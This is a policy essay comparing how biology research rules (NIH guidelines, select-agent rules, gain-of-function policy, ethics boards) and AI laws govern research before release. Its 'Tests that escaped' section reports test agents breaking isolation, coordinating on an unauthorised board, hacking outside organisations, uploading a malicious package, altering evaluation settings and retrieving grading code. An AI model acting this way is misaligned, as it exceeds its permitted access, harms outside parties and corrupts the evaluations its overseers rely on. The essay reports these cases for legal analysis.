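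In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Scientists could look up which of four levels of containment an experiment needed, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or giving a microbe resistance that could make a medicine useless. A committee at each university checked the scientist's classification, and NIH decided hard cases with advice from a national committee. Researchers who disagreed could argue with NIH but could not appeal to an independent body. The main penalty was loss of funding, which NIH imposed in 1981 on Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had put recombinant genes into two patients abroad without approval.

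NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, after specialists concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria most laboratories used could not start an epidemic. Experiments supported this conclusion. When NIH scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus, the mice hardly ever became infected. By the early 1980s, most recombinant experiments needed little or no advance review. NIH could make these changes quickly because Congress had not fixed the rules in a statute.

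The lack of a statute also left companies free to ignore the guidelines. Several bills in 1977 would have covered them, but none passed. This affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to work under the strictest containment, and in September 1978 it flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to use a suitable laboratory. Genentech, a start-up with no NIH grant to lose, had made the hormone weeks earlier. But private funding was not its only advantage, because Genentech also used synthetic DNA, to which the strict rule for natural human genes did not apply.

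Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap within its own borders. In 1976, Harvard's plan for a higher-containment laboratory alarmed Mayor Alfred Vellucci, and the city council called for a moratorium on the riskier work. It appointed a review board of residents from outside the field, who heard scientists on both sides for months and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. In February 1977, the council put this into an ordinance that bound every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. Companies later needed a city permit, but Biogen still opened there in 1982, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The ordinance evidently didn't drive firms out, though Harvard and MIT surely did more to attract them.

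NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the agency's guidelines with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. In a table of the changes, NIH (2026) explains that each institution would need NIH to approve an assurance of compliance, which would last four years. The draft was still under consideration in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks policy changes for researchers.

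### The select-agent rules

Congress took a different approach to materials that terrorists might use. In 1995, a member of a white supremacist group bought plague bacteria by post, and the next year Congress ordered controls on transfers of such organisms. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress passed a statute in 2002 that also controls possession. Anyone who wants to possess one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the federal health or agriculture department. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes people such as fugitives and most convicted felons.

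Under the select-agent rules, a laboratory that meets the published security and safety conditions does not have to persuade an official that its research is worth doing. Officials judge individual experiments only in a few cases, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to the drugs that treat it. A laboratory denied registration can appeal to the department in writing within 30 days and then go to court. These features make the rules more predictable than most licensing systems, and the rules bind private laboratories as well as public ones.

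In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research* (2010), Dias and colleagues analysed publications on anthrax and Ebola to see whether the laws had harmed research. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But researchers left the field faster than they left research on a comparison bacterium that was not on the select agent list. Federal spending per paper rose two- to fivefold. Compliance probably explains part of that increase, but Congress was also spending heavily on biodefence, and new laboratories take years to publish, so the study cannot show how much of the increase came from the rules.

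Registration is also weak against insiders and mistakes. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory, who would have had little trouble getting access under the new rules. In 2015, the Army discovered that its registered laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had for years been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed.

### The bird flu papers

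In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. NIH had funded both projects, and nobody had reviewed them for this danger before they began, so the dispute that followed was about whether to publish the results.

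The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, weighed the papers' value against the chance that someone would misuse them. In late 2011 it unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials then failed to find a lawful and practical way to give those details only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers. In his revision, Fouchier made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

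The board could only advise, so the journals could have published over its objections. The Dutch government had real power over Fouchier. It insisted that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology that needed a licence under EU rules, much as American officials had treated Bernstein's encryption code. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. The next year a Dutch court held that the rules' exemption for basic scientific research did not cover the paper. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence, and European scientists still have no clear answer.

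By the time either body acted, the teams had made the viruses and many people had heard how they did it. American policy therefore turned to reviewing experiments before they began.

### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such experiments are called gain-of-function research. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume as exceptions.

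The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began sending the riskiest proposals to a committee of federal officials. The committee asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It reviewed only a few projects, partly because it relied on the funding agency to refer them. It did not publish its members' names. A 2024 policy would have covered more pathogens and made scientists and universities screen their own work first. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

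The replacement took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that does two things. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The outcomes are:

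- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making its hosts more susceptible;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, but the 1976 guidelines had banned some similar work under other names. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and notes that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

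Research that could accidentally lead to one of the seven outcomes needs a review. Suppose a virologist adds mutations to a bird flu virus to see whether it can then infect cattle. The government probably cannot fund this, because it is an attempt to change the virus's hosts. If the virologist alters the virus for another purpose but might change its hosts by accident, the project can go to review. The virologist declares that possibility in writing and, with a university committee of at least five experts, weighs the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the virologist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming banned research. A single national board then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

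The national board is called an independent third-party body, but the funding agencies set it up, officials can sit on it, and the policy gives its members no fixed terms or protection from dismissal. The board must report on its recommendations each year. The policy gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and their university may also be held responsible. Even failing to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous can lead to the same loss of funding.

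Critics object most to the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear it will confuse researchers. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The same report quotes the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the policy is meant to scare people away from infectious disease research in general. About 40 projects remained suspended under the 2025 order, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some experts expect the country to be less prepared for the next outbreak.

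Wain-Hobson defends the open wording because no list could cover everything biologists might do. Open wording does help when scientists keep inventing new experiments. The policy covers "mirror" organisms, for example, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules and which no older list of pathogens would include. However, researchers have to guess how officials will interpret "significant" and may lose five years of funding if they guess wrong. Schuett and colleagues want AI rules to become more specific over time, but American pathogen policy has become less specific, moving from 15 named agents and seven types of experiment in 2012 to potentially any pathogen in 2026.

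One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance meant to reduce the uncertainty, and another gives them 180. The 120-day deadline passed on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's page still listed NIH's guidance as awaited later that month, and NIH was keeping the research it had already flagged on hold.

### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards exist to protect the people whom scientists study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in about 400 Black men in Alabama without treating them, even after penicillin became available. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that led to today's system. A board of at least five people, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, must approve most federally funded research on human beings. NIH's *Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (2026)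 requires institutions to certify that approval. The board asks whether the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and whether participants can give informed consent. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond, but no official at the institution can overrule the refusal.

Columbia law professor Philip Hamburger argues in *The New Censorship* that this is a licensing system for speech. Federal rules define research by its aim of contributing to "generalizable knowledge", so people need permission because they want to learn something and tell others about it. A journalist can ask strangers about their drug use without permission, while a sociologist asking the same questions might have had to wait for a board's approval. Hamburger compares this to the licensing of printers in seventeenth-century England, which the First Amendment was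 meant to rule out. In his view, the government cannot avoid this problem by using grants to make universities do the licensing.

Defenders reply that the boards protect people who bear the risk and often cannot judge it. This argument is strong for drug trials, because injecting someone with a drug is not speech, and the men in Alabama could not have protected themselves from doctors who lied to them. It is weaker for interviews with willing adults, as the government partly conceded in 2018, when revised rules excluded journalism and oral history and exempted many surveys.

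Boards can also delay research that protects patients. In a Johns Hopkins project in Michigan, hospitals used a short hygiene checklist and greatly reduced dangerous catheter infections. In 2007, federal officials found that the project should have gone through fuller ethics review, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the officials relented early the next year.

Under the rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. This protects inquiry from officials who fear its conclusions. Robertson also distinguished the risks of doing research from the effects of using its findings in defending a right to research. But the restriction means that an ethics board would be the wrong body to review a dangerous AI training run, where the people most at risk never enrolled and cannot consent.

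### Senator Paul's proposed board

Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, want to take the final decision on risky biology research away from the agencies that fund it. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. No agency could fund "high-risk" life sciences research without the board's approval. The category covers gain-of-function research and other dual-use experiments on listed dangerous pathogens, and the board could add to the list by majority vote.

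The board would have 120 days to decide each case, and its majority vote would bind the agency. The board could also set minimum safety and security measures or suspend funding for work already under way. For emergency research, an agency could provide temporary funding if the board had not answered within 15 days.

The bill would protect the board's independence better than the July 2026 policy protects that of its review body. The president would appoint the members but could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to report those reasons to Congress. Members could not have been federal employees in the previous three years, and staff of the funding agencies could not try to influence a decision. These protections may not fully hold, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield the heads of executive agencies from dismissal.

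The bill would help researchers less than it would help the funding agencies' critics. The board would weigh 11 factors, including threats to public health, expected benefits and safer alternatives, and none of them would be decisive. The head of an agency could ask to meet the board about a refusal, but the bill gives the scientist no appeal. A scientist might try suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the 11 factors would give a judge little basis for ruling a decision wrong. The board would also have the final say on what its own definitions mean, so it would largely decide how far the rule reaches.

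*Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026) supports giving the final say to an independent body instead of NIH. The case is good, since an agency that chose a project and wants it to succeed will have trouble judging its dangers fairly. But a board whose only job is preventing disasters may reject too many projects, and requiring it to consider benefits helps only if its members take those benefits seriously.

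A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2, according to *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), from Senator Rand Paul's office. The bill reached the Senate's calendar that September and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. The full Senate appears not to have voted on it by early December.

### Laboratories without federal money

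Even if Congress passed Paul's bill, a company could pay for a banned experiment itself. The main controls differ in how far they reach beyond federally funded projects:

| Control | Privately funded project at a university with federal grants | Company with no federal money |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | Covered | Voluntary |
| Select-agent rules | Covered | Covered |
| July 2026 policy | University must identify and report it, but the funding ban does not apply | Encouraged to follow |
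| Research ethics boards | Depends on the university and the study | Covered mainly for trials of drugs and medical devices |
| Risky Research Review Act (proposed) | Disclosed in some cases, not reviewed | Not covered |

A footnote in the July policy acknowledges the gap, explaining that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. For now, the policy warns that laboratories that ignore its standards may find it harder to get federal money later. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, noted in November that further legislation or regulation covering private research was still to come.

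Officials are using federal research funding to influence private DNA suppliers indirectly. Starting in July 2027, a new national policy will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow its screening rules, according to Harvard Medical School's summary. This gives suppliers that want university customers a reason to screen orders. But suppliers that sell only to private buyers don't have that reason, and because screening every order costs money, firms that skip it could undercut their competitors.

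This kind of pressure works in biology because university laboratories depend on federal grants. An AI company can treat the government as one customer among many, and Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms even though it risked losing the Department's business. A rule for frontier AI would therefore have to bind companies directly. Such a rule would be harder to enact, because Congress would have to pass a statute, and harder to defend in court, because the government has more freedom to choose what it funds than to restrict what people do with their own money. Copying the July policy for AI would burden federally funded university teams but would not cover the largest private training runs.

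The select-agent rules and the Cambridge ordinance are better precedents for AI because both bind private laboratories. Both also depended on officials being able to find what they regulated. Anthrax has to be kept in a freezer, and Cambridge could inspect the laboratories within its boundaries. A data centre large enough for a frontier training run is at least as easy to find as a freezer. Model weights are much harder to track, because a thief can copy them without anything going missing.

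The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A federally funded scientist may use an AI model to design a more contagious virus but may not make it. This follows the old distinction between inquiry and experiment, and it allows a great deal of harmless modelling to continue. The exemption is safe only while it remains difficult to turn such a design into a living virus, and the policy tells the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor progress.

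## How do AI laws treat research inside the laboratory?

AI laws mostly place duties on developers when they release a model, and leave much of the earlier work unregulated. This makes sense if a model can do little harm until outsiders use it, but in the summer of 2026 models being tested at several laboratories broke into other organisations' computers. Lawyers now disagree about whether the EU's research exemption protects the companies that ran the tests.

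### The European exemptions

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions" (text from ETO AGORA).

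Article 2(6) exempts a model because of its purpose, and the exemption can last as long as the model exists. A model that a university team builds and uses only to study how language models learn never comes under the Act. A company that plans to sell its model cannot use Article 2(6), but it can rely on Article 2(8) until the launch. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that Article 2(8) covers "product-oriented" research. Under the same recital, ordinary AI products remain subject to the Act when scientists use them, as when a chemist consults a commercial chatbot.

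A harder case is a model that a company builds to automate its own AI research and never sells. The company could argue that the model's only purpose is research. Officials could reply that Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, and that work meant to produce next year's product is product-oriented. If the company won, the Act would not apply at any stage to a model that might make AI development too fast for people to check the results.

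### The American clauses

California's SB 53 has no research exemption. Instead, its size thresholds and its definition of "deploy" limit how it applies to research. The definition excludes giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company can let outside testers use an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

New York exempts accredited colleges when they do academic research, but California's SB 53 does not. Its $500 million revenue test does not separate sales from tuition fees and research grants, so a rich private university that trained a model above 10^26 operations could count as a large frontier developer. This is mostly hypothetical for now, because such a run would still cost about $75 million in late 2026, on Salvador's figures.

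Universities are more likely to have trouble with fine-tuning. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a university group downloads a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it slightly, the group may, on a literal reading, have trained a frontier model. Counting only the developer's own computing would be more sensible, but the bill does not settle the point. The European Commission's guidelines handle this better. As a rule of thumb, they treat someone who modifies another developer's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing, which here would be 10^26 operations.

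The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for universities or for research. Its definition of "deploy" contains the same exception for developing and evaluating a model, but this mainly spares the company a transparency report. Other parts of the bill apply well before release:

- A large developer may not develop a frontier model until it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts with the Commerce Department and paid a fee.
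- It must send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- The Commerce Secretary may issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

If a company lent an unreleased model to an outside laboratory for testing, that would not count as deployment, but the Secretary could still stop the test.

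"Large" here means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The spending test would exclude almost every university. It would also exclude a start-up that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, though the Secretary's emergency power would still apply, since it covers frontier developers of any size.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. "Loss of control" of a model counts even if nobody dies or gets hurt. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours and disclose whether it involved internal use. The attack on Hugging Face, which the state definitions may miss, would almost certainly qualify. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a cautious company might report every agent that briefly ignored an instruction. Small developers would have more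 reason for caution than they do in California, because the bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for frontier developers of any size.

### Tests that escaped

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI has also reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The agents harmed an outside company and also interfered with the experiment, which makes its results harder to trust.

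Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September assessment, it said the Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes the error in the first three cases to Irregular, an outside company helping with the tests. The models entered three organisations' systems without permission. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where it could have reached people unconnected to the experiment. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

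LawAI lists Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, among the other laboratories that disclosed similar serious failures. Google later confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems. In early September, MLex (2026) reported another case in which OpenAI's models had attacked a German website.

None of these incidents appears to have killed or injured anyone, but the organisations affected had their security breached by an experiment they had never agreed to join. This harm did not depend on anyone selling a model, so a law that applied only from the product launch would have come too late to prevent it.

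The two companies' cases require different precautions. A check of the network connection would probably have prevented the Claude intrusions, and a general rule could mandate one with little burden on research. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal software. For that kind of failure, monitoring during the test and a fast way to stop it matter more than a certificate obtained beforehand.

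These were also safety tests, meant to find dangerous abilities before the public got access. If a law made testing expensive enough, companies might do less of it and release models they understood less well. This is a good reason to exempt tests from some paperwork, but not from containment or accident reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into what companies do with models internally.

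### The EU's planned investigations

Both companies told the European Commission about the first incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's AI Office later found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies replied on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January. The Commission would publicly confirm only that it was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

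The companies' obvious defence is Article 2(8), which exempts testing a model before release. The Commission could answer that the tests became real-world tests once the models reached real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, takes a similar view and told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an escaped agent. This is persuasive as policy, but the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial, such as trying a driving system on public roads, much better than an accident.

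The Commission has also suggested that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. This argument is hard to apply to testing outside the EU, because the Act's definitions concern supply on the EU market or a company's own use of a system in the EU. An American company testing a model on American computers has supplied nothing to anyone in Europe.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who takes a third view. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official thinks happened with Hugging Face. However, the Act's main duties are precautions. A company cannot properly assess a risk after the model has escaped, so a duty that began with the escape would be impossible to fulfil,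 and Fuller's list rules out laws that require the impossible.

The Commission's best argument seems to rest on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing those models as well as from selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer such models in Europe. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If Article 2(8) excused everything that happened before a release, the reference to development would mean very little. The companies can reply that Article 55 covers the models they have already released, not the unreleased one that escaped. That reply would fail for any model already on the European market at the time of the test, because Article 2(8) protects only activity before a model reaches the market.

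OpenAI could also argue from the dates, because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation. The Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident individually, which Lagodinsky considers "not enough for legal certainty". He is right that companies need to know which duties apply to a test before they run it. He thinks legislators should update the Act if the exemption does cover tests that escape. They could do this without licensing research, for example by keeping Article 2(8) but requiring containment and incident reports for any test of hacking ability.

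### General bans on research

General laws can also be much stricter than licences. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, their summary of the bill covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. They had not introduced the bill by mid-September.

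A permanent ban, unlike Salvador's licensing design, would make no exception for a company with unusually good containment. Supporters can argue this is an advantage, because no official could be lobbied or frightened into approving a system that nobody knows how to control.

A ban is predictable only if people can tell what it forbids, and the published definition does not specify whose performance a system must match or at which tasks. Models already do better than most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming while failing at things that people find easy. A developer also could not safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. Prosecutors and judges would have to decide these questions after the training, so the ban would give officials much of the discretion that a general law is supposed to remove. A ban on training above a fixed amount of computing would be clearer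 but would also stop harmless projects.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to restrict some research as well as large training runs, because it thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researcher Scher and three colleagues proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

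The ban on research follows from the limit on training, because a fixed limit protects people less as algorithms improve. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to the material in a nuclear bomb and better algorithms to nuclear science. If the trend Salvador reports continues, a limit that is just low enough today would be about eight times too high in two years. Governments could keep lowering it, but they would have to police a growing number of ordinary computers.

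The argument is coherent if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. But the proposal would restrict inquiry itself, which has the strongest moral claim to protection. A mathematician who improves a general optimisation method may not know whether it brings superintelligence closer, and AI safety and capabilities researchers use many of the same methods. In the United States, a ban on publication would also have to pass the demanding test for prior restraints. A limit on training runs would be much easier to justify to someone who doubts MIRI's estimate of the danger, since it leaves people free to think and publish.

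### Researchers who test other people's models

Many people who look for faults in AI models do not work for the companies that made them. Companies' terms of service often forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, so an outside researcher who tries to do so may lose their account or face a lawsuit.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was not to sue people for good-faith research that followed the usual rules for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, was not to suspend their accounts for such research. The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that researchers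 should be able to appeal against a suspension.

American law gives these researchers little protection. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime statute for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it is less useful to someone studying whether a model discriminates. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from a copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, partly because the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outsiders.

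The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it reserves stronger protection for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess the largest developers. IVOs would get access to a developer's records and staff, and immunity from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed later caused a catastrophe. An unlicensed graduate student who found a fault in the same model would get neither. This applies the agency model to testers, and a drawback is that outside testers are useful partly because nobody chose them.

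In the EU, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that supports the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies should give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not retaliate against them for their findings, subject to conditions. This comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but the companies still choose whom to admit.

A safe harbour should protect a tester only from the company whose model is being tested. The incidents of 2026 also involved outside evaluators. If an escaped model damages a business's systems, the business should be able to claim compensation from whoever ran the test. Legislators could make reasonable containment a condition of the protection.

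### What four researchers may do

The table compares what four kinds of researcher may do without an official's approval. The open-weight developer is a start-up that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue. The state and FRONTIER columns are alternatives, because the bill would displace most of the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
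|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Train and study a model built only for science; a commercial release brings duties | Train and test at any size; above the threshold, California requires incident reports and a report on release, while New York exempts academic research | Train and test at any size; above the threshold, report incidents and publish a report on release |
| Independent tester | Test within the company's terms; some protection if a signatory of the code admits the tester | Test within the company's terms, with no special protection | The same, and report incidents confidentially; only licensed IVOs get guaranteed access and immunity |
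| Open-weight developer | Train and publish weights, after notifying the Commission and meeting the safety duties | Train and publish weights, with a short report on release | The same, unless an emergency order forbids it |
| Frontier company | Train, test and release, with risk duties; how far these cover tests before release is disputed | Train, test and release under its own published framework; New York also requires a filing first | Train, test and release after filing a statement and paying a fee, unless an emergency order forbids it; IVOs assess the largest companies' internal use |

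## Which model is easier to hold to account?

There must be a way to make developers explain, reverse or pay compensation for dangerous decisions, and to make the government do the same when it stops a harmless project or lets a dangerous one through. These aims can conflict, because if an official can stop a project overnight, the developer will find it hard to challenge that decision in time.

### Who can stop a developer?

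*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that still makes a difference. It finds that outsiders have little control over AI laboratories. In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access as employees and cited bank supervision as a model. But a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, and it has powers that an evaluator who can only look and publish lacks. It can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can freeze a product or demand more capital.

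The paper asks laboratories to begin on their own by publishing who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and how long each model took to build and to check. A contract would then let an outside supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, halt listed actions such as starting a run above a compute threshold, and legislation would come last. The paper also explains why the power to stop is not enough. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A supervisor who understood it no sooner would have had no reason to stop anything between May and July.

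The case for starting voluntarily is weaker. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older institutions, from football referees to quarantine, and find that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. However, they chose the list themselves and did not compare it with voluntary schemes that failed. They also expect customers to prefer laboratories that can name who checked a model, but they offer no sales evidence, and a hospital might buy the most capable model instead. They admit that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

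The paper's claim that outsiders at most laboratories "cannot stop anything" also leaves out governments. The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and the European Commission can now seek a model's withdrawal and fine a provider that refuses. But officials have used or received these powers mainly for models already on the market, so the claim is more accurate for training and internal use.

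### Should officials have this power at all?

Suppose Congress creates a licensing agency. A nonprofit laboratory applies to train a large model to study how such systems deceive people, and the agency refuses because it considers the laboratory's containment inadequate. Legal scholars disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with the refusal.

Hamburger, the critic of research ethics boards, objects to the power itself. In *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014), he compares agencies to the English kings who claimed a right to bind subjects by proclamation and punish them in special courts such as the Star Chamber. He argues that constitutional law developed to end such power by leaving binding rules to legislatures and binding judgments to courts. By this reasoning, the refusal is unlawful even if the containment is hopeless, because Congress should have banned unsafe training by statute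 and the government should have had to prove its case to a judge and jury.

Craig disputes the history, arguing that the English Parliament has long given administrative bodies power by statute. That matters because a king who acts without Parliament is a poor comparison for an agency that acts under a law Congress passed. *Early Prerogative* (Hamburger, 2016) replies that people could develop constitutional ideals against such power even while some of it survived. *Hamburger’s “Is Administrative Law Unlawful?” (With Spoilers!)*, a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, adds that Hamburger's argument has little or no force outside the United States because it relies on the strict separation of powers in the US Constitution.

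The Supreme Court has accepted only a small part of this view. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), it held that people have a right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks penalties from them for fraud. But in 2025 it rejected a claim that Congress had given too much of its legislative power to the communications regulator, as Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2025) explain in *Summer 2025 Update*, a supplement to their casebook. The laboratory might therefore get a jury if the agency tried to fine it for training without a licence, but probably not if the agency refused it a licence.

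Davis, who also criticised judges for leaving discretion unreviewed, thought that governments could not do without it. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he proposed to confine discretion with rules, structure it through openness and check it through supervision and review. In the case of the refused laboratory, the agency would confine its discretion by publishing a rule on containment. Davis thought a rule need not state a general principle, so the agency could publish imaginary applications and say how it would decide each one. It would structure its discretion by publishing reasons and past decisions, so that the laboratory could compare its containment with that of a company that got a licence. To check the agency's discretion, a senior official and then a court would review the refusal.

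In a review of the book, Reiss (1970) objected that Davis had no before-and-after studies showing that these measures reduce injustice. Rules can also create discretion, because officials choose which of them to apply. Reiss guessed that openness protects people best but is the easiest safeguard to evade. An AI agency could evade it by phoning a laboratory and suggesting that it withdraw its application, leaving no refusal to publish.

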